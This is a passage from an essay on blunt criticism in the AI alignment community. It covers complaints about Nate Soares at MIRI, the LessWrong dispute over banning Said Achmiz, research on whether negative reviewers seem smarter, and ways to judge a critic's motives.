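Several people defended Soares. Gillen found him about as respectful as Kwa, by Gillen's own somewhat idiosyncratic standards, but said that he himself was unusually compatible with Soares's style. Kwa agreed with caveats, and still found Soares difficult after reading the guide. Turner himself reported that a fair number of current and former MIRI employees had basically fine interactions with Soares. Soares didn't accept that he was breaking community norms. He thought that people bring different norms to a conversation and that each side violates some that the other considers basic. He still accepted more of the responsibility, as the senior person, when a conversation went badly.

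Barnett gave the most balanced account. He described rants that made people feel dumb for asking a question, and great relief on days when meetings went well. He also said he learned a lot, was grateful for the mentorship, and would probably join the project again. He thought Soares could have given basically the same feedback without making anyone feel bad.

One reader suspected that something other than bluntness was going on, since the community had already thought a lot about bluntness. The details support this. Soares distinguished his frustration with Turner from his later despair with Hebbar's team, when he talked quietly, struggled for words and often used annoying parables, which is hardly blunt. The guide's twelve headings on failure modes include condescension, disdain, lashing out and retaliation. Someone who had agreed to hear unsoftened verdicts would not have agreed to any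 of those.

Kurt Brown, who did office work at MIRI in 2017 and 2018, made a similar distinction. He complained about Soares's anger over matters unrelated to research, such as bread running out and a bicycle pump. Soares thought Brown's descriptions were accurate but lacked some context, and apologised. Jacob Steinhardt, who wasn't close to the situation, judged from these accounts that the behaviour was far outside acceptable norms. He thought MIRI should set limits on it rather than expect staff to put up with it.

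If that's right, the case is mainly evidence about harsh feedback and anger. It is still relevant to consent, because people disagreed about whether a warning would have changed anything. Soares gave the example of walking past a whiteboard when two people ask for his opinion. He doubted that anyone would refuse to hear it after a warning about his frustration or despair. Barnett would have liked a warning but doubted that it would have changed anyone's decision to join. Turner and Brown, however, wrote that they would have refused if they had known.

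All of them were judging in hindsight or guessing. Soares may be right that few people refuse, but that could be either because they are happy to accept his manner or because they think they would lose their only chance to hear from him. Turner mentioned another difficulty, that many people, himself included, aren't good at leaving a conversation once it starts to feel bad.

A commenter who disagreed with Turner thought the demand for warnings was one-sided. The commenter argued that if blunt people have to warn that they may hurt someone's feelings, people who object to bluntness should have to warn that they may silence someone's opinion. This is a reasonable point about discussions between equals, where either side can walk away, but it is weaker when one person is mentoring the other.

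### Conditions for consent

MIRI later set up something close to a consent procedure. Its new research manager, Lisa Thiergart, announced that she would manage new research staff by default and that they wouldn't have to interact with Soares. If he wanted to manage researchers again, anyone considering working under him would read the guide and reports like those in the thread, and talk to people who had worked with him. They would start with a trial period and could change managers if it went badly. Soares had also suggested that MIRI consider giving new employees warnings or notes about him.

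A newcomer asking for a verdict on three sentences doesn't need anything that elaborate, but a critic can rely on consent only if it meets similar conditions.

Consent to bluntness should be informed. Barnett wrote that it was hard to see how bad the experience could be until you were in it, so a general warning that someone is "blunt" isn't enough. One reader suggested that Soares's guide should be shorter, with concrete examples of his best and worst conversations and how many people had reported each. A critic could show a newcomer two or three replies they had sent to others, with the names removed. The newcomer could also ask for a blunt verdict on a minor idea before the one they care about most.

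Consent should also be specific. "I declare Crocker's rules" sets no limit on who may be blunt, on what subject, or for how long. A newcomer could instead write, "Please tell me in private by Friday whether you would drop this idea, and why. You needn't soften it." That request clearly doesn't invite comments on the newcomer's intelligence, or the same criticism in front of their colleagues.

The newcomer must be able to withdraw consent to bluntness without explaining why or admitting defeat. A time limit helps because consent then ends automatically. If the newcomer asks for a gentler tone before then, the critic should soften the tone but continue the criticism, because stopping altogether would teach the newcomer not to ask again.

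The hardest condition to meet is that nobody is penalised for refusing. Suppose a mentor replies within a day to people who have declared Crocker's rules and within a month to everyone else. Newcomers are technically free to refuse, but those who do may waste a month on a doomed idea. To avoid this, the mentor would have to give them the same verdict and reason just as quickly, with a few courteous words added. A training programme could also ask participants privately, after admitting them, which kind of reply they prefer, and send courteous replies to anyone who doesn't answer.

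## The charge that bluntness serves the critic

A newcomer can consent to bluntness and still suspect that it mostly benefits the critic. This charge covers three different complaints. A blunt critic may push work onto the author, gain standing by looking clever, or avoid having to explain a verdict and having to be right about it. A critic can do one of these without doing the others. For example, someone who writes "This won't work" in a private email doesn't gain standing but does avoid explaining the verdict.

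### Who does the work

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the complaint about work in his August 2025 post *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*. Said Achmiz had commented on the site for many years and often asked authors for definitions and examples. Habryka had spent around a hundred hours almost every year trying to change how Achmiz commented, and then banned him for three years.

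Habryka thinks critics have an easy job at every step. A critic who asks a question doesn't have to defend a claim of their own. If the author answers well, the critic can take credit for drawing out the explanation, and if the author answers badly, the critic has exposed a bad idea. Critics can also leave at any point without anyone minding, whereas authors usually feel obliged to respond. Habryka guesses that an acceptable answer takes about five times as long to write as the criticism. At that rate, three critics who each spend an hour on a post create 15 hours of work for its author. He doesn't consider this imbalance a problem where people trust each other, but thinks a hostile critic can use it to wear down almost any author, however good the writing.

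Zack M. Davis, who calls Achmiz a friend, replied in May 2026 with *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*. Habryka had agreed with users who value LessWrong because it forces them to get their arguments together. Davis answered that a forum can do this only if commenters point out errors, including small ones. He called the ratio of the author's effort to the critic's irrelevant. Checking is often easier than producing, he argued, so any useful critic will ask questions that take longer to answer than to write. He added that if authors want the truth, determined critics are checking their work for free, and readers can vote down silly questions. Davis also thinks thorough answers earn more respect than the questions do, which makes up for the author's extra effort.

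Davis's most serious objection is that Habryka didn't address the merits of the criticism. One example is a dispute over an essay on yeast. Its author said it taught readers enough to make hard cider from apples, and Achmiz pointed to cider-making instructions warning that naive methods give poor results. Davis complains that Habryka treated this as one more insinuation against the author, without discussing whether Achmiz was right.

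Davis is right that nobody can call a criticism a waste of time without asking whether it is correct. But authors have limited time, even if they welcome every correction, so effort still matters when they decide which criticisms to answer. The typical complaint Habryka quoted doesn't include misrepresentation, and Davis infers from this that users don't think commenters misrepresent posts. However, Habryka raises that problem a few lines later, when he describes commenters who derail a discussion with very confident assumptions about what the author meant.

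Much of what Habryka objected to was indirect rather than blunt. In 2018 Achmiz put two quotations from the yeast essay side by side and added only "Hm." Davis explains that Achmiz was implying that the author was wrong to treat skills in fantasy stories as a model for teaching real ones. In Brown and Levinson's terms, "Hm." is an off-record hint, and an author who gets one has to work out what the objection is before answering it. According to Davis, Habryka wrote that he could have handled open disdain, because people could have argued with it. Achmiz wasn't always so brief, and Davis found that Habryka had praised a 750-word comment of his in the same discussion.

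Habryka accepts that mathematicians also ask polite questions that hint at a flaw in a proof. But in a healthy department, the tone of voice usually shows what the questioner thinks, and people who keep asking questions with easy answers lose standing. These checks mostly disappear on a text forum with a changing audience. Davis defends the questions, arguing that a critic who asks for an example may not know whether the author has one, and that "I think you're bluffing" would be worse. Both points seem right, so critics should ask questions when they are undecided and otherwise say what they think, which is an argument for bluntness.

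The dispute was about a general critic who commented on finished posts, often unasked, so it only partly applies to alignment proposals. A newcomer with an early idea has usually asked for a verdict. The idea may have taken ten minutes to write, or less with a language model's help, while the researcher in the earlier example of an invented week spent 20 minutes finding what was wrong with it. The critic can therefore put in more effort than the author, rather than less.

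The critic's freedom to leave does carry over, and it matters most when the critic hasn't given a reason. Suppose a senior researcher needs 6 minutes to write a reason, and without it a newcomer spends two hours looking for the flaw. Omitting the reason saves time overall only if an hour of the researcher's time is worth more than twenty of the newcomer's. Some of those two hours may be good practice, but the people Wentworth left to find their own flaws also had exercises and a group to work with. The complaint about work is therefore a good one against critics who omit the reason, but it is weak against those who omit only the thanks, because that omission doesn't leave the newcomer searching for a flaw.

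### Looking clever

The best-known evidence that critics gain standing from being negative comes from the psychologist Teresa Amabile's 1983 paper "Brilliant but Cruel". According to The Dish (2014), she showed 55 students excerpts from two New York Times book reviews by the same reviewer. She had removed the reviewer's name and edited each excerpt into a positive and a negative version. The students thought the negative reviewer was smarter, but also crueller and less warm. The paper's abstract, which Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent* reproduces, describes two studies and reports that negative reviewers seemed more intelligent and expert even when independent judges had rated the positive review as better and more forceful.

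This shows that critics have an incentive, but not that they act on it. Some evidence that they do comes from experiments. *The cruelty incentive* (Progress Focused, 2023) summarises two that Amabile and Glazebrook published in 1982, in which people judged more harshly when they felt insecure about their intellectual standing or expected a higher-status audience. Robitzski's *How to Look Smarter, According to Science* describes another, apparently Gibson and Oberlander's from 2008. The researchers told some people to try to appear smart while assessing a film and an essay, and told others to try to be likeable. The first group rated both works lower than the likeable group or a control group did. They also picked worse films to assess, apparently to have more to criticise. Neither summary gives the size of these effects.

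There is also evidence that criticism damages a critic's standing. Across the twelve studies of product reviews in *Are Critics More Credible?*, Kim and Goodman (2023) found that people generally considered negative reviewers less credible than positive ones. They think this is because readers expect praise. In one study, 372 students rated reviewers of various products and services. For batteries and chocolates, negative reviewers scored 3.94 for credibility and positive ones 4.61. For public parking and the driver's licence office, where people expect complaints, the scores were 4.21 and 4.24. Most people in alignment expect early ideas to fail, so if this explanation is right, rejecting one would neither hurt a senior researcher's reputation nor help it much.

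The evidence closest to alignment comes from the 2022 NeurIPS conference. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 24,000 ratings of the quality of reviews there. People who hadn't written the paper under review showed no strong preference for positive or negative reviews. In a separate experiment, the researchers padded ten reviews with useless repetition, from an average of 268 words to 755, and the average rating rose from 3.73 to 4.29 out of 7. Participants rated the review rather than the reviewer's intelligence, but a critic who wanted to impress them would have done better to be long-winded than terse.

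Goldberg and colleagues also found that authors rated reviews of their own papers 1.4 points lower when the reviews recommended rejection than when comparable reviews recommended acceptance. A newcomer who accuses a blunt critic of showing off may likewise be reacting to the verdict, and might also have objected to a polite rejection.

The studies suggest that some critics are harsh in order to look clever, but give little reason to think this explains most blunt replies to newcomers. A senior researcher who answers a stranger in private has secure standing and no audience to impress. The motive is more plausible when the reply is in a public thread or comes from someone with two years' experience who wants to seem more senior.

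When critics do have this motive, their tone may be the smaller problem. The people who wanted to appear smart changed their judgements as well as their wording. A critic like that may reject a good idea, and thanking the newcomer first wouldn't correct the mistake. Progress Focused also describes Justin Berg's research on circus acts. Berg suspects that people undervalue creative ideas because they are rewarded for tearing ideas down. Managers, who choose which acts to produce, predicted audiences' reactions no better than laypeople did. Creators were more accurate about each other's acts, especially the most novel ones. But a follow-up experiment suggested a different explanation, that people become less open to new ideas when they spend their time evaluating ideas rather than generating them. This may apply less to senior researchers, who do both.

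### Status in alignment

In a forum discussion about holding builder-breaker tournaments for alignment proposals, one commenter argued that breakers usually have little to gain. Whoever solves alignment will be admired, but breaking proposals annoys people and shows little talent if most are easy to break. The commenter had offered $1,000 to anyone who changed their view, and nobody had taken up the offer.

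The commenter saw Eliezer Yudkowsky as an exception, because he had staked his reputation on alignment being extremely hard and so had a status motive to show that proposals fail. The commenter thought Yudkowsky might also have made bad proposals embarrassing on purpose, to get people to criticise their own ideas first, and that this put them off sharing ideas at all. Another participant agreed that Yudkowsky had built a lot of status by breaking other people's proposals.

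This is a guess about Yudkowsky's motives, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it. The same theory implies that every builder has a motive to overlook flaws, which is a reason to want breakers. The second participant suggested copying computer security, where leaderboards and cash bounties reward people who find flaws. It doesn't matter if a bounty hunter is vain, because the company pays only for flaws that its own engineers can confirm.

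People on LessWrong disagree about whether criticism benefits the critic. Under the announcement of Achmiz's ban, one commenter called it a thankless job. The commenter argued that if a critic is right, readers forget both the post and the comment that debunked it, but if the critic is wrong, the embarrassing comment stays up. In the commenter's view, a quick "clarifying" question is therefore safer. Habryka disagreed, citing Paul Christiano's list of agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky, then the second most upvoted post in the site's history. Both could be right, because a long critique of a famous person can build a critic's reputation, while two lines to an unknown newcomer do almost nothing for it.

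### Verdicts that nobody can check

In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), Yudkowsky praised a few alignment researchers by name. He said work in the rest of the field seemed to him "mostly fake or pointless or predictable".

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, posted an angry reply complaining that Yudkowsky and perhaps MIRI dismissed everyone else's work without giving much detail, even though MIRI had itself chosen research only very indirectly related to alignment. Shimi didn't think anyone had given a good argument that researchers couldn't align systems built with current methods. He thought people gave Yudkowsky's opinion more weight than the arguments deserved because Yudkowsky had helped found the field. Shimi said he kept having to reassure stressed newcomers that they could work on alignment without mastering decision theory.

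Shimi later apologised for having been needlessly aggressive and uncharitable, and for dwelling on status, though he still thought the underlying issues mattered a lot. Several commenters had already said that he misrepresented Yudkowsky, who had praised some of the same people Shimi held up as counterexamples. One read Yudkowsky as objecting that the work missed the main problem, and compared him to someone worried about ageing who keeps meeting people with cures for cancer. Another defended people who say their own field is in a bad state when they honestly believe it, and thought social pressure against saying so makes many sciences unhealthy. Rob Bensinger of MIRI liked the idea of giving more concrete feedback on particular research directions, and said more explanation would follow.

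A later commenter called the apology an unhealthy act of deference and accused Yudkowsky of raising his own status by demeaning other people's contributions. Shimi did have something to apologise for, because he had been harsh as well as blunt, but his complaint about missing detail didn't depend on his tone.

Yudkowsky gave much more useful criticism in the same discussion. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had proposed that AI systems should run only on hardware that first checks a mathematical proof of their safety. Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would be. People can prove limits on the rounding errors in a neural network's arithmetic, but he saw no way to get from that to a proof about what the system is trying to do in the outside world. Omohundro gave the example of a robot butler that must not leave the premises, where engineers could formally represent the robot's location and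 the property's boundaries and prove things about both. Yudkowsky later argued that a system's learned picture of the world wouldn't exactly match the world, so a theorem about that picture might guarantee nothing about the world itself.

Yudkowsky was blunt here too, telling Omohundro that the properties people can prove have nothing to do with safety. But Omohundro could see from the criticism how to answer it. He could describe a theorem that connects the network's numbers to the robot's behaviour, and other people could judge whether it did, so status and motive hardly matter in an exchange like that.

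Researchers can't answer the remark about the desert, because they can't tell whether it applies to their own papers. Yudkowsky did have a general standard, that work should help with superintelligent systems or teach him something he couldn't have said in advance, but only he can apply the second part. He could hardly have written a separate objection to every paper in the field, but one or two typical examples would have let readers check his reasoning.

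*Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026), which compares reviews by people and by language models, describes criticism as more useful when evidence, examples or reasoning support it. The forum commenter who offered $1,000 had trouble finding such criticism in alignment, where breakers who would describe a failure in detail seemed very scarce.

A critic who writes "This won't work" also takes almost no risk of looking foolish. If the newcomer drops the idea, nobody will find out whether the critic was right. If somebody makes a similar idea work years later, the critic can say it was a different idea. "This fails if the model lies" is much riskier for the critic, because the newcomer might show that the method still works in that case. However, "Thank you so much for sharing this, but I don't think it's promising" is as safe for the critic as the bare verdict. The complaint about unexplained verdicts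 is the most serious of the three, and it applies equally to polite and blunt critics.

### When both sides gain

A critic's convenience doesn't show that the learner loses. Edmund Landau's printed form helped both sides.

Whether bluntness hurts a newcomer depends on whether the critic would otherwise have replied courteously or not replied at all. Suppose a courteous reply would save a newcomer 10 hours of work and a blunt one 9, because some people take in less when they are upset. If the critic was going to answer anyway, the newcomer loses an hour through bluntness and the critic saves three minutes. But suppose the critic would answer 60 per cent of newcomers if they had to be courteous, and 90 per cent if they could be blunt. The average newcomer then saves 0.6 × 10 = 6 hours if courtesy is required and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 hours if it isn't. Newcomers gain in this case because bluntness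 is convenient for the critic, who therefore answers more of them. Requiring courtesy would be better for newcomers only if the critic still answered more than 81 per cent of them.

Tough criticism can also accompany good outcomes for the author. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) concludes that strong criticism isn't necessarily bad news. The most informative response from authors was to match their reply to the type of criticism rather than accept or resist everything. The link with impact is only a correlation among papers that journals went on to publish. Reviewers may press harder on work that matters more, and a demanding review can also be courteous.

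A critic's motives matter most when the newcomer can't check the reasoning. If a vain critic correctly points out that a second AI gets no reward for reporting hidden flaws, the newcomer can check that objection regardless of the critic's vanity. But when the critic says only "This won't work", the newcomer has to rely on the critic's judgement, and anything that distorts that judgement makes the verdict less informative.

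Suppose 80 per cent of early ideas are bad. An impartial critic rejects 80 per cent of the bad ideas and 30 per cent of the good ones, so a rejection raises the chance that an idea is bad from 80 to about 91 per cent. A critic who wants to look clever rejects 95 per cent of the bad ideas and 80 per cent of the good ones. A rejection from that critic raises the chance only to about 83 per cent, so the newcomer learns very little from it.

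### Telling the cases apart

People can't observe a critic's motives directly, but they can look at how the critic behaves when bluntness is no longer convenient.

| Question about the critic | What a yes suggests | Why the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Would they soften a reply if it cost them nothing? | They really were blunt to save time. | A critic who says no may honestly believe that blunt wording is clearer. |
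| Do they give a reason that the learner can check? | They accept the risk that someone will prove them wrong. | A critic may leave out the reason and still be right. |
| Do they accept bluntness in return? | They think bluntness is useful, whoever is on the receiving end. | Bluntness from a newcomer costs a senior researcher very little. |
| Do they withdraw a verdict that someone has shown to be wrong? | They care more about being right than about seeming right. | People may disagree about whether anyone has shown it. |

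AI tools now allow a rough test of the first question. In *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), reviewers acknowledged that an AI tool had made their comments clearer, more specific or easier to act on, but didn't find it particularly helpful. They saw reviewing as a matter of intellectual judgement rather than polishing prose, and some thought that elaboration could wait for the authors' rebuttal. Some took the tool's suggestions as criticism of their reviews and dismissed them. Effort therefore isn't the only thing that stops critics from improving their comments. But using the tool still took some effort, since reviewers had to read the suggestions, and those short of time often ignored it. The suggestions were also mostly about clarity and detail, which critics ought to value even if they don't care about courtesy.

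In the Achmiz dispute, each side accused the other of being unable to take bluntness. *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* quotes a writer who found Achmiz rude and dismissive of other people's hurt feelings, but sensitive to insults himself. Davis objects that Habryka threatened to ban him after he used scornful language about people who wanted more moderation. Habryka had also asked people who criticised his conduct for some courtesy, because having to justify every decision makes moderation so burdensome. He makes much the same complaint on behalf of authors.

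A newcomer learns little from this test unless they see how a senior researcher takes bluntness from people whose opinions affect that researcher, such as funders, employers and respected rivals. Even then, a thick-skinned critic may take bluntness well without noticing that it hurts other people. Nate Soares's case also shows that warning people and apologising don't guarantee that the next conversation will go better.

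The last test is hard to apply when the verdict is vague. Habryka had named the writers Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich among the people Achmiz discouraged from using LessWrong. Alexander told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him. Falkovich had written in 2018 that he came to see Achmiz positively once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Habryka replied that Alexander had probably forgotten a conversation from around 2019, and that Falkovich's case was complicated. Alexander later said he didn't remember the conversation but basically trusted Habryka. Davis thinks this undermines Habryka's other reports of complaints, but readers who trust Habryka's memory will think Habryka had little to withdraw.

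A verdict about a specific flaw is easier to withdraw. The Alignment Research Center judge who had misremembered an entrant's proposal could admit the mistake because both of them could check the proposal. Critics can also take back their tone and keep the verdict, as Shimi did.

A newcomer can try two of these tests at once by asking, "What would change your mind?" A critic with a definite objection can usually answer in a sentence, for example by asking for a version of the method that still works when the model lies. If the critic says that nothing would, or that the newcomer will understand with more experience, the newcomer should give the verdict less weight and ask someone else. If the critic doesn't reply, the newcomer has learned very little, because the critic may be busy.
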